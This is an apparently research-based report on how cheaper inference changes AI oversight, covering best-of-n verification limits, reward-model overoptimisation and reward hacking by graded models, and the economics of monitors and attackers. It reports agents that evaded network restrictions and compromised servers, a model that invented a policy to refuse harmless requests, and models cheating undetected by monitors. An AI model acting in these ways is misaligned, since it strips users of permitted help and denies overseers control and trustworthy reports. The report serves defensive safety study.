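| Draws | At least one good answer exists | User gets a good answer | User gets a bad answer | User gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 17% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Extra draws make this system more useful but also raise the share of users who get a bad answer from 4.5% to 33%. If getting no answer is harmless and a bad answer is dangerous, using one draw is safest.

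A system that picks the best of many answers needs a safe default for when none of them pass its checks. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a system that draws several plans for operating a power grid and checks each plan's format, compliance with safety and budget rules, and physical feasibility. If no plan passes, the system falls back on a safe option, such as doing nothing. Drawing more plans makes this fallback rarer, which is an improvement only if the checks are good.

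The ceiling is lowest on hard tasks, where people are most tempted to retry. With the same verifier and p = 0.01, only 15% of accepted answers are good. Verifiers that sound fairly strict can also set a low ceiling. The code experiments in *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) include artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If the strictest accepted every correct program, and a tenth of all programs were correct, only 31% of accepted programs would be correct. Rejecting 99% of wrong programs would raise that to 92%.

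Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the effect on simple programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

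Stroebl and his co-authors then subtracted a penalty for each bad program delivered. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a good program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though they treated inference as free. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty is high enough, the best choice is not to attempt the task at all. In the example above, where two in three accepted answers are good, delivering answers does more harm than good if the penalty for a bad answer is more than twice the benefit of a good one.

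### Using cheap draws to be stricter

Later work mostly accepts this ceiling and looks for the best way to work within it. Iyengar proves that the loss from wrongly accepted answers is at most the number of answers drawn times the average false acceptance rate, so it is small with a good verifier and few draws. He recommends measuring the model and the verifier on a small labelled sample before choosing how many answers to draw and how strict to be. In his tests, this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case.

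When a coding agent made only one attempt per task, a fixed filter lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct work and there was no other attempt to use instead. With four or more attempts, a strict filter was the better choice.

A verifier that gives scores therefore offers a partial way around the ceiling. Raising the score needed for acceptance lowers both t and f, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses how this trade-off affects the quality of the selected answers. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts t from 0.9 to 0.3 and f from 0.05 to 0.005. The share of accepted answers that are good rises from 67% to 87%, but the system needs an average of 29 draws per accepted answer instead of about 7, because it rejects most of the good answers too. Cheap inference makes those extra draws affordable. This method doesn't work with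 a set of tests that a program either passes or fails, because there is no threshold to raise.

The verifier's error rate also needs to be measured again whenever the model changes. Iyengar found that the ordinary tests in one benchmark accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and his co-authors' finding that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, because a weaker model can write many more wrong programs to begin with.

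Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its mistakes. About 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its mistakes, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model is safer overall, but its mistakes are much harder for the tests to catch. With reward models (models trained to score answers), Iyengar could remove this effect by resetting the threshold for each model.

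### Overoptimisation

A stricter threshold helps only while higher scores mean better answers. Overoptimisation occurs when selecting more strongly for a flawed score stops improving true quality or starts to reduce it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The highest-scoring of many answers is often one that the reward model scored too highly.

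In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of the selected answer changes as the number of candidates, n, increases. Human labels were expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then selected answers with the smaller models and scored those answers with the large one.

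They described the strength of selection by how far the delivered answers drift from the original model's usual ones:

drift = log n − (n − 1)/n

This drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.4 for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later showed that the formula gives an upper bound rather than the exact drift. For instance, if a model gives the same answer every time, picking among its answers causes no drift.

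With d as the square root of the drift, Gao and his co-authors found that the gain in true quality follows a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the drift is four times what it was at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

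The decline can be slow. If quality peaks at 100 draws, the formula implies that the gain does not disappear until about 5 million. An operator who spent the entire saving from a 13-fold price fall on going from 100 draws to 1,300 would get slightly worse answers, losing about 9% of the gain.

Better reward models allow more selection, but they need data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

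√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the permitted drift. Once log M is smaller than K, more draws no longer help. Even with plenty of draws, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 13,000 would raise the gain by only about 17%. The researchers tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 draws, but they used a large reward model in place of people, as in the earlier study.

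Developers can also stop strengthening selection before quality falls. Khalaf and his co-authors prove that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which makes the best setting easier to find. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for that setting, but it needs examples with both a reward-model score and a measure of true quality. They also study a softer version of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. Both approaches limit the damage from a flawed score.

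*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers because reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably atypical, so the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's score.

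On school maths problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On harder, more varied reasoning tasks, ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while the version with the penalty fell only to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did best on these tasks, at 22.1%. The tests used a small language model and a weak reward model, so the declines may be larger than in current commercial systems.

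### Filtering for safety and then ranking

A developer might use one model to remove unsafe answers and a reward model to pick the most helpful of the rest. The reward model can still pick an unsafe answer that the filter missed. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how the reward model scores the few unsafe answers that remain. If their highest scores tend to beat those of the safe answers, generating more answers makes an unsafe choice more likely.

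In a simulation, 1% of all answers were unsafe but passed the filter, and their scores varied much more than those of safe answers. The share of delivered answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. Picking at random among the answers that passed kept the share near 2.3%, so picking the highest-scoring answer caused the increase.

The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and his co-authors drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard and ranked the rest with a reward model. They used a separate classifier to measure which answers were actually unsafe. With the reward model Beaver, the unsafe share of delivered answers rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were the same both times, so the choice of reward model determined whether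 extra draws made the output safer.

Limiting how strongly the system favours high scores gives some protection in the worst case, but it can lose some of the benefit of a good reward model. With the Skywork reward model, a version with this limit delivered unsafe answers 8.7% of the time. The limit also can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has already accepted.

Selection can help more when the score includes safety. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that over 90% of responses were safe when the system picked from ten answers using scores for both helpfulness and harm, compared with 60% for an earlier safety-training method. The two systems were also trained differently, so picking from ten answers may explain only part of the improvement.

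### Exact verifiers

A proof checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules of its formal language. If it works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof (f = 0), however many the system draws. If it wrongly rejects a valid proof, the system only has to draw more. If one draw in 10,000 succeeds and each costs a cent, a proof costs about $100 on average, or about $8 after a 13-fold price fall. The main limit is the price of inference, provided the model has some chance of success.

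Weaker ways of selecting answers benefit much less from extra draws. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 draws per problem on a set of maths problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Majority voting and reward models missed most of the extra correct answers, and the best result from these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Software tests are only partly reliable for picking the best answer. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. Such tests become less reliable as the AI generates more programs. If each bad program has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 100 will almost certainly pass. Tests can also reject correct programs. For 35 of the 122 programming-contest problems Brown and colleagues checked, the tests failed at least one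 solution that the dataset listed as correct.

Tests can also leave out part of what people want. In one example from Stroebl and colleagues, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. The accepted program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, and the basic tests missed the error because they used only whole numbers. Formal proof has a similar problem. If a specification requires only that a program return a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

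The requirements that matter for safety are often ones nobody wrote down. Suppose a shop's checkout tests don't check for data leaks, and 1% of the programs that pass them leak customers' data. Then 1% of the programs the system delivers will leak data, whether it generates ten candidates for each or a million. Adding a check for leaks would help, but someone has to think of it.

### Building a strong verifier from weak ones

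Most tasks have no exact verifier, so researchers have tried combining several weak ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines scores from reward models and model judges, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. On one set of college-level questions, a small model was right about 64% of the time with a single answer. Curves fitted to the results level off at about 84% with Weaver and 72% with majority voting, compared with 99% for coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct. On a harder set, the fitted curves level off at 69% for Weaver and 72% for a simpler combination of verifiers.

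Iyengar's analysis of Weaver's published data also gives mixed results. On competition maths, the answer with Weaver's highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of draws, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by model judges. On graduate-level science questions, Weaver's choice was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for answers chosen with a single judge call.

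Asking more judges does not always help either. A majority vote raises the ceiling only if it reduces f relative to t. On the maths problems, going from one judge call to nine raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting made those answers more likely to be accepted. Shared errors like these also limit ensembles of monitors. On the science questions, nine calls reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter, and the share of correct answers delivered rose by up to 4.8 percentage points. An operator needs labelled examples to know whether voting will help.

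### The cost of a delivered answer

If an answer costs g to write and v to check, and the system stops at the first accepted one, the average inference cost is:

cost per delivered answer = (g + v) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

cost per good answer = (g + v) / (pt)

Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol writes 2,000-token answers for 2 cents each, and GPT-6 Luna checks each one for about 0.05 cents. The table compares the lenient and strict thresholds from the earlier example, assuming each bad answer does $10 of damage.

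| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of delivered answers that are good | 67% | 87% |
| Average draws per delivered answer | 7.4 | 29 |
| Inference per delivered answer | $0.15 | $0.59 |
| Inference per good answer | $0.23 | $0.68 |
| Inference per good answer after a 13-fold price fall | $0.02 | $0.05 |
| Damage from bad answers per good answer | $5.00 | $1.50 |

The strict threshold is already worthwhile, because 45 cents of extra inference prevents $3.50 of damage. Cheaper inference barely lowers the total cost, since most of that cost comes from the verifier's mistakes. Human review of every delivered answer, at the $8.33 per review assumed earlier, would cost more than the damage it prevented. If a bad answer did $1,000 of damage, human review would be worthwhile, provided the reviewer could recognise most of the bad answers.

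Best-of-n need not add much delay, since the model can write all the answers at once. Stopping at the first accepted answer is slower but uses less compute. In Iyengar's tests on programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

### Training the gain into the model

Best-of-n pays for n answers every time someone asks a question. A developer can instead train the model to produce the kind of answer that the verifier would have picked. This costs more at first, but afterwards each question needs only one answer. If training costs T and each answer costs c, training becomes cheaper after this many questions:

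T / ((n − 1) × c)

With n = 16, answers at 2 cents and training at $100,000, the break-even point is about 333,000 questions. A popular chatbot would reach this number quickly, while a company with a few hundred difficult engineering problems would do better to keep drawing many answers. If answers became 13 times cheaper and the cost of training stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to about 4.3 million questions. In practice, training also uses a lot of inference, so its cost would fall too.

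The verifier also limits how much training can improve answers. Gao and his co-authors found that when they trained a model against the reward model, true quality again peaked and then fell, though the peak was somewhat higher than with best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar declines with methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

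A flawed verifier can also do more lasting harm in training than in best-of-n. With best-of-n, an operator who finds a flaw can replace the verifier without changing the model. But a model trained on the verifier's choices may have learned to exploit the flaw, and may need retraining. One remedy is to check the training examples once with a more accurate and expensive method, which may be affordable even if running it on every answer is not. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing cheating solutions from the initial examples kept cheating near zero throughout later training.

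## Which other checks are limited by the number of model calls?

Best-of-n checks an answer just before a user sees it. Developers can also use model calls while building the model. They can grade its attempts during training, screen its training text, and have another model describe what its internal parts respond to.

### Graders in training

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at each task, and the model may learn to exploit the grader's flaws.

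McAleer's proposal to train monitors against a model that tries to fool them also applies to graders. In the talk that Brown gave on his behalf, McAleer suggests using such a grader throughout reinforcement learning, rather than adding a little alignment training at the end. He worries that a short final stage might teach the model to behave well only on the tasks in that stage, and that the developer would find this hard to detect.

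The grader can learn this way only on tasks with known answers, so the developer has to rely on the grader's skill carrying over to other tasks.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how well such skill carries over from one kind of exploit to another. They trained one model to exploit a reward model, and trained a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During later training, they cut the reward for any answer that the Auditor found suspicious. An Auditor trained on coding exploits scored 0.84 at recognising them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One trained on sycophancy scored only 0.58 on coding exploits, and one trained on needlessly long answers scored 0.55. With no Auditor, models gamed 61.3% of coding tasks. The coding Auditor reduced this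 to 19.6%, and the sycophancy Auditor only to 48.2%.

Transfer between sycophancy and long answers was much better, at 0.75 to 0.77, so transfer seems to depend on how similar the exploits are. Training a model only to game coding tests also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. A model could therefore learn to cheat where the grader is weak and then cheat elsewhere too.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids the need for known answers by using two reward models. The researchers train a third model to find responses that one reward model scores highly and the other scores badly, and treat these responses as bad. Human reviewers agreed that the responses were bad in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on which of three leading reward models was attacked. One of the three gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt,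 and another to responses that left out punctuation.

Adding about 1,000 of these examples to the reward model's training data let reinforcement learning run for three times as many steps before the model began exploiting the reward. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. But results improved little after two rounds, and adding more examples made them worse. The method also can't find a flaw that both reward models share. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, similarly found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, and that combining several kinds worked better.

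### What grading costs

Graders can use as much compute as the model they train. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues ran 64 GPUs for about 120 hours, 32 to train a model and 32 to run a judge that reasoned before scoring. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding a judge raised total compute from 35 to 58.5 GPU-hours. *JURY-RL* (2026) reports that a training step on maths problems took about 100 seconds with known answers, 180 with a model as judge and 300 with a formal proof checker. Reusing stored results brought later steps with the proof checker closer to 100 seconds.

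Extra grading can also be a poor use of compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a method that scores each step of a solution by generating many continuations from it. These continuations took up 91% of the tokens generated. The method beat ordinary training when both had the same number of training updates, but finished 14.3 percentage points behind with the same number of tokens.

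A cheap grader is sometimes enough. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Grading 1,000 responses cost between $0.08 and $133.20, depending on the grader and how it was set up. Grading a run of 96,000 responses would cost about $43 with the small open-weight model Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. Models trained with Gemma scored on average only one point lower than those trained with the best grader tested, though the researchers never trained a model with Opus as grader. Some weak graders did harm. Qwen3 8B performed worse after training on its own grades than it had before.

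Testing a judge on a fixed set of examples does not reliably show how well it will train a model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reasoned before answering with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the immediate judges trained better writing models, as rated by a larger model. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the model being trained.

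Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges trained better models, but only after the judges had learned from the written reasoning of the stronger model used as the reference. Without this step, their reasoning judges failed too. Raychev and colleagues did not include this step, which may explain why their results differed.

Even a model trained with one of the successful judges in Liu and colleagues' study learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that prohibited them, and praise its own refusal. The reference judge gave these answers high scores. So did GPT-4.1 on a separate writing test, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Spending more on the judge had produced cheating that stronger judges also missed.

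*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that penalising the cheating a monitor detected still left high rates of cheating that the monitor could not detect.

If calls were free, a developer could have the best available grader reason at length about every attempt. The next limit would be a lack of ground truth, although extra calls can sometimes supply it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), human experts graded the first proofs used to train a verifier. Later, the verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further calls checked whether the errors it reported were real. A proof passed if none of the reported errors was confirmed. This process entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its results agreed well with experts' judgments.

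This works because confirming a reported error in a proof is easier than finding one. It would be harder to apply to business advice, for example, where a mistake may become clear only months later.

### Screening training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for information related to biological weapons, using a corpus of 550 billion tokens. They first searched every document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review, and a small classifier checked the rest.

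The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Without the keyword search, it would have had to process about 12 times as many documents and would have used roughly 10% as much compute as training, if all documents were of similar length. The full screening run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

The researchers also tried removing every document the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. In the final stage of training, this removed 9.4% of documents, compared with 5.0% with the classifier. The extra classifier calls therefore mainly kept harmless scientific text from being removed.

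The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, contained much less knowledge of the targeted topics and showed no measurable loss of other abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore this knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards could withstand.

A stronger model might judge borderline documents better, but it would cost more. The table shows the cost of input alone at September 2026 prices. The larger corpus is an assumed 30 trillion tokens, and the keyword search forwards 8.5% of the text.

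| Model | 550 billion tokens, all | After keyword search | 30 trillion tokens, all | After keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $55,000 | $4,700 | $3 million | $255,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.1 million | $94,000 | $60 million | $5.1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5.5 million | $470,000 | $300 million | $26 million |

Price limits this check, especially for a large corpus and a strong model. If prices fell 13-fold, Sol could read all 30 trillion tokens for about $4.6 million, less than it now costs to read only the flagged documents. The developer could then drop the keyword search, which misses dangerous text that doesn't use the listed terms.

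Speed matters less for screening data than for a monitor that blocks actions, because no user is waiting for the result. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, suggests screening data with a larger, slower classifier than the one used to check live conversations.

Screening can also be more precise if it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.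 Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, though all the models were small by current standards.

Labels don't have to be perfect. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could work well if they set it to remove more text, though this also removed more harmless material. Running their classifiers took only a small fraction of the training compute.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a less ambitious practice of removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

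If calls were free, the best model could judge every token of the training data in context. People would still have to decide what to remove, which is difficult when the same facts can help develop either a vaccine or a weapon. A developer also has to train a model on the filtered data to learn whether the filter worked, and cheaper inference does little to reduce that cost. Rathi and Radford filtered medical content because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

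Removing dangerous information from the training data also doesn't stop a model from using that information when it appears in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found this with their filtered models. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with dangerous information in the prompt.

### Describing a model's internals

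Rathi and Radford labeled tokens using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many "features". Each feature tends to be active on certain kinds of text, such as legal language or the names of cities. Descriptions of these features could help overseers find those related to deception or dangerous knowledge, but there are far too many for people to describe by hand.

In the automated method, a language model reads passages where a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. In a separate call, a model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The better the predictions match the real activity, the higher the description's score. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Later versions often ask the scoring model simpler yes-or-no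 questions.

Writing a feature description is now very cheap. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the cost at about $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o-mini and up to $0.0035 with GPT-4o. Scoring descriptions can cost much more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to describe 540 features and $45 to score the descriptions.

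*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tests its own descriptions of a language model's features. The agent writes new passages, checks whether they activate the feature, and revises the description four times. This takes 13 calls and costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o-mini, 34 times as much as a single attempt. With frontier models, the estimated cost is up to about $0.125.

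The table applies these figures to a model with a million features.

| Method | Cost for a million features | After a 13-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, GPT-4o-mini | $200 | $15 |
| One attempt, GPT-4o | $3,500 | $270 |
| Agent with GPT-4o-mini | $6,000 | $460 |
| One attempt with GPT-4.1, plus scoring | $93,000 | $7,100 |
| Agent with a frontier model | $125,000 | $9,600 |

Even the most expensive of these is affordable for a large developer, so the quality of the descriptions matters more than their price. Quality is hard to measure because the tests can be misleading. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 data. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the neurons' real activity, while a rule that used only the order of the passages in the file reached 0.23.

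A common yes-or-no test has a similar flaw. The scoring model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. In one large public set, passages had an average of 3.6 marks where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule based only on the number of marks was right about 97% of the time, with both kinds of passage weighted equally. Models that read the description were right 84% of the time. The rule required information about how many marks the inactive passages had, but a version without it still reached about 90%.

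The descriptions do contain information about the features. On passages without these clues, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' real activity when it received the right description, and 0.01 when it received another feature's description. Chen also did not find that the flaws change which features or methods rank highest, so the scores may still be useful for comparisons.

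Good scores don't establish that the features affect what the model does. Chen cites research in which features from models with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored close to those from trained models. A description can also predict when a feature is active but miss what the feature causes the model to do.

If calls were free, agents could revise every description many more times, but the descriptions might not become more accurate if the agents were optimising a flawed score. The next limit would therefore be the lack of a reliable test of whether a description is right. One option is to change a feature's activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts, but this would take many more calls. Human attention would also become a limit, since reading a million descriptions at five seconds each would take about 1,400 hours. A model could search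 them instead, but it would miss any dangerous feature with a harmless-sounding description.

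## Under what conditions does cheap inference favour the defender?

When inference gets cheaper, attackers can afford more of it too. An outside attacker, such as a criminal trying to get a chatbot to write malware or looking for vulnerabilities in a company's software, buys inference at the market price. A misaligned model under oversight has only the compute its operator gives it, so prices affect it indirectly, when the operator decides to run more agents or let each one work for longer.

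A misaligned model can also get more compute than its operator intended if it can run programs on other people's machines. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through unauthorised channels, used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get around network restrictions and compromised servers at both companies.

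### An illustrative model

A simple model shows when a price fall helps an outside attacker. Suppose the attacker has a budget B and the price of inference is p, so the number of attempts is proportional to B/p. The defender spends D on checking, which buys D/p of effort. The chance that an attempt succeeds falls as this effort rises, at a rate set by an exponent a:

expected successes = k × (B/p) / (D/p)ᵃ

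Here k is a constant. If a is 0.5, doubling the checking effort cuts the chance of success by 29%. If a is 1.5, doubling it cuts the chance by 65%. When the price falls by a factor g for both sides and their budgets stay the same, expected successes change by a factor of:

g¹⁻ᵃ

The table applies this to the three rates of price decline used earlier.

| Exponent a | Price falls 40% | Price falls 5-fold | Price falls 13-fold |
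|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times as many successes | 2.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 1 | No change | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 0.77 times | 0.45 times | 0.28 times |

If the exponent is 0.5, a defender would have to spend 13 times as much money to keep successes at their old level after a 13-fold fall in price.

The exponent a is unlikely to be constant in practice. In the earlier ensemble examples, adding a second monitor cuts misses from 20% to 4% if the monitors' mistakes are independent, an exponent of 2.3. If the monitors share a blind spot, it cuts misses only to 11.1%, an exponent of about 0.85. Going from three monitors to ten with the same blind spot gives an exponent of about 0.01. More checking helps the defender until most of the remaining misses come from shared blind spots. After that, cheaper inference mainly helps the attacker.

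Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured something close to this exponent. They trained classifiers of many sizes on tasks such as recognising spam, then attacked them with an algorithm that searches for a short string of tokens that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They defended the classifiers by repeatedly attacking them and training them on the results. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

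They then measured how much compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate against spam classifiers as the defender used more compute for training. When the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own, whatever the size of the classifier. The exponent was therefore below 1, and doubling both sides' compute helped the attacker. But larger classifiers were harder to attack for a given amount of defensive compute. If that trend continues, attacking very large classifiers could eventually take more compute than defending them.

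These results may not carry over to monitors. The defender's compute went into training rather than into checking each case, and the main attack used the classifier's internals, which customers of a closed model can't see. Classifiers trained against attack strings at the end of a prompt also did not reliably resist attack strings at the beginning.

### When the operator sets both budgets

The same reasoning applies to a misaligned model, except that the number of attempts depends on how many sessions the operator runs. Suppose a fixed share of sessions includes an attempted harmful action, the price of inference falls 13-fold and the operator's oversight budget stays the same. The table shows how the number of undetected harmful actions changes.

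| Sessions after the price fall | Checking effort per session | Undetected actions, a = 0.5 | Undetected actions, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 13 times | 0.28 times | 0.02 times |
| 4.6 times as many | 2.8 times | 2.7 times | 0.97 times |
| 13 times as many | Same | 13 times | 13 times |

The middle row uses last year's growth in the world's capacity to run agents. An operator who uses cheaper inference to check existing work more closely benefits even if the exponent is low. If the operator only runs more agents, there will be 13 times as many undetected actions unless the oversight budget also grows.

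Unlike a company facing outside attackers, the operator can decide which tools the model uses and pause every copy of it after detecting one attempt. But the operator may also pay for the model's search for weaknesses, if reinforcement learning rewards cheating that the grader misses. The table also assumes that attempts rise with the number of sessions. A capable model with hidden goals might instead wait for one good opportunity, and then the quality of the checks would matter more than the number of sessions.

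### Traffic, accounts and the cost of an attempt

A company defending a public service has to check all its traffic, while an attacker pays only for attempts. At the 4 cents per check assumed earlier, checking a day's 10 million conversations costs $400,000, while 10,000 attempts at the same price cost $400. If the price falls, both bills shrink by the same factor, so the defender still spends a thousand times as much.

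Growth in traffic weakens the defender's position. If the company's traffic grows 4.6-fold while its checking budget stays the same, a 13-fold fall in price lets it afford only 2.8 times as much effort per conversation. An attacker whose budget also stays the same can make 13 times as many attempts. With an exponent of 1.5, expected successes would then rise to 2.7 times their old level, whereas without the traffic growth they would fall to 0.28 times that level. The company can avoid this by increasing its checking budget in proportion to its traffic.

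The company can also raise the cost of each attempt by means other than inference. Suppose it bans an account after ten attempts on average, and a new account costs the attacker $10. Each attempt then costs $1 for the account and 4 cents for inference. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $1.04 to just over $1.00, so the attacker can afford less than 4% more attempts. The company can afford 13 times as much checking, so even with an exponent of 0.5, expected successes fall to 0.29 times their old level. Where bans and identity checks work, they can matter more than the exponent.

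Attackers may also give up if attempts no longer pay. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the condition for this:

chance of blocking an attack > 1 − (cost of an attack / benefit of success)

If an attempt costs $1 and a success is worth $100, the defender has to block more than 99% of attempts to make attacking unprofitable. If the cost of an attempt falls 13-fold, the defender has to block more than 99.92%. The miss rate the defender can allow therefore falls by the same factor as the attacker's costs. When checking also becomes 13 times cheaper, the defender can keep up without spending more only if 13 times as much checking cuts the miss rate at least 13-fold.

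### Repairs

Defenders can also search for weaknesses before release and remove them, so that later attempts fail however many there are. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this process eventually leaves nothing to exploit. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each unrepaired one has at least a probability ε of being found in each round of testing. The chance that any remain after t rounds is then:

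chance that some remain ≤ N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each in a round, a defender needs about 1,150 rounds to be 99% confident that none remain. If each round cost one-thirteenth as much, the same money would pay for nearly 15,000 rounds.

The proof assumes that every repair works and that every later update preserves it. Neither is certain with AI models. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* notes that a repair can stop the original exploit but still fail against a later one. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training disrupted a model's safety training.

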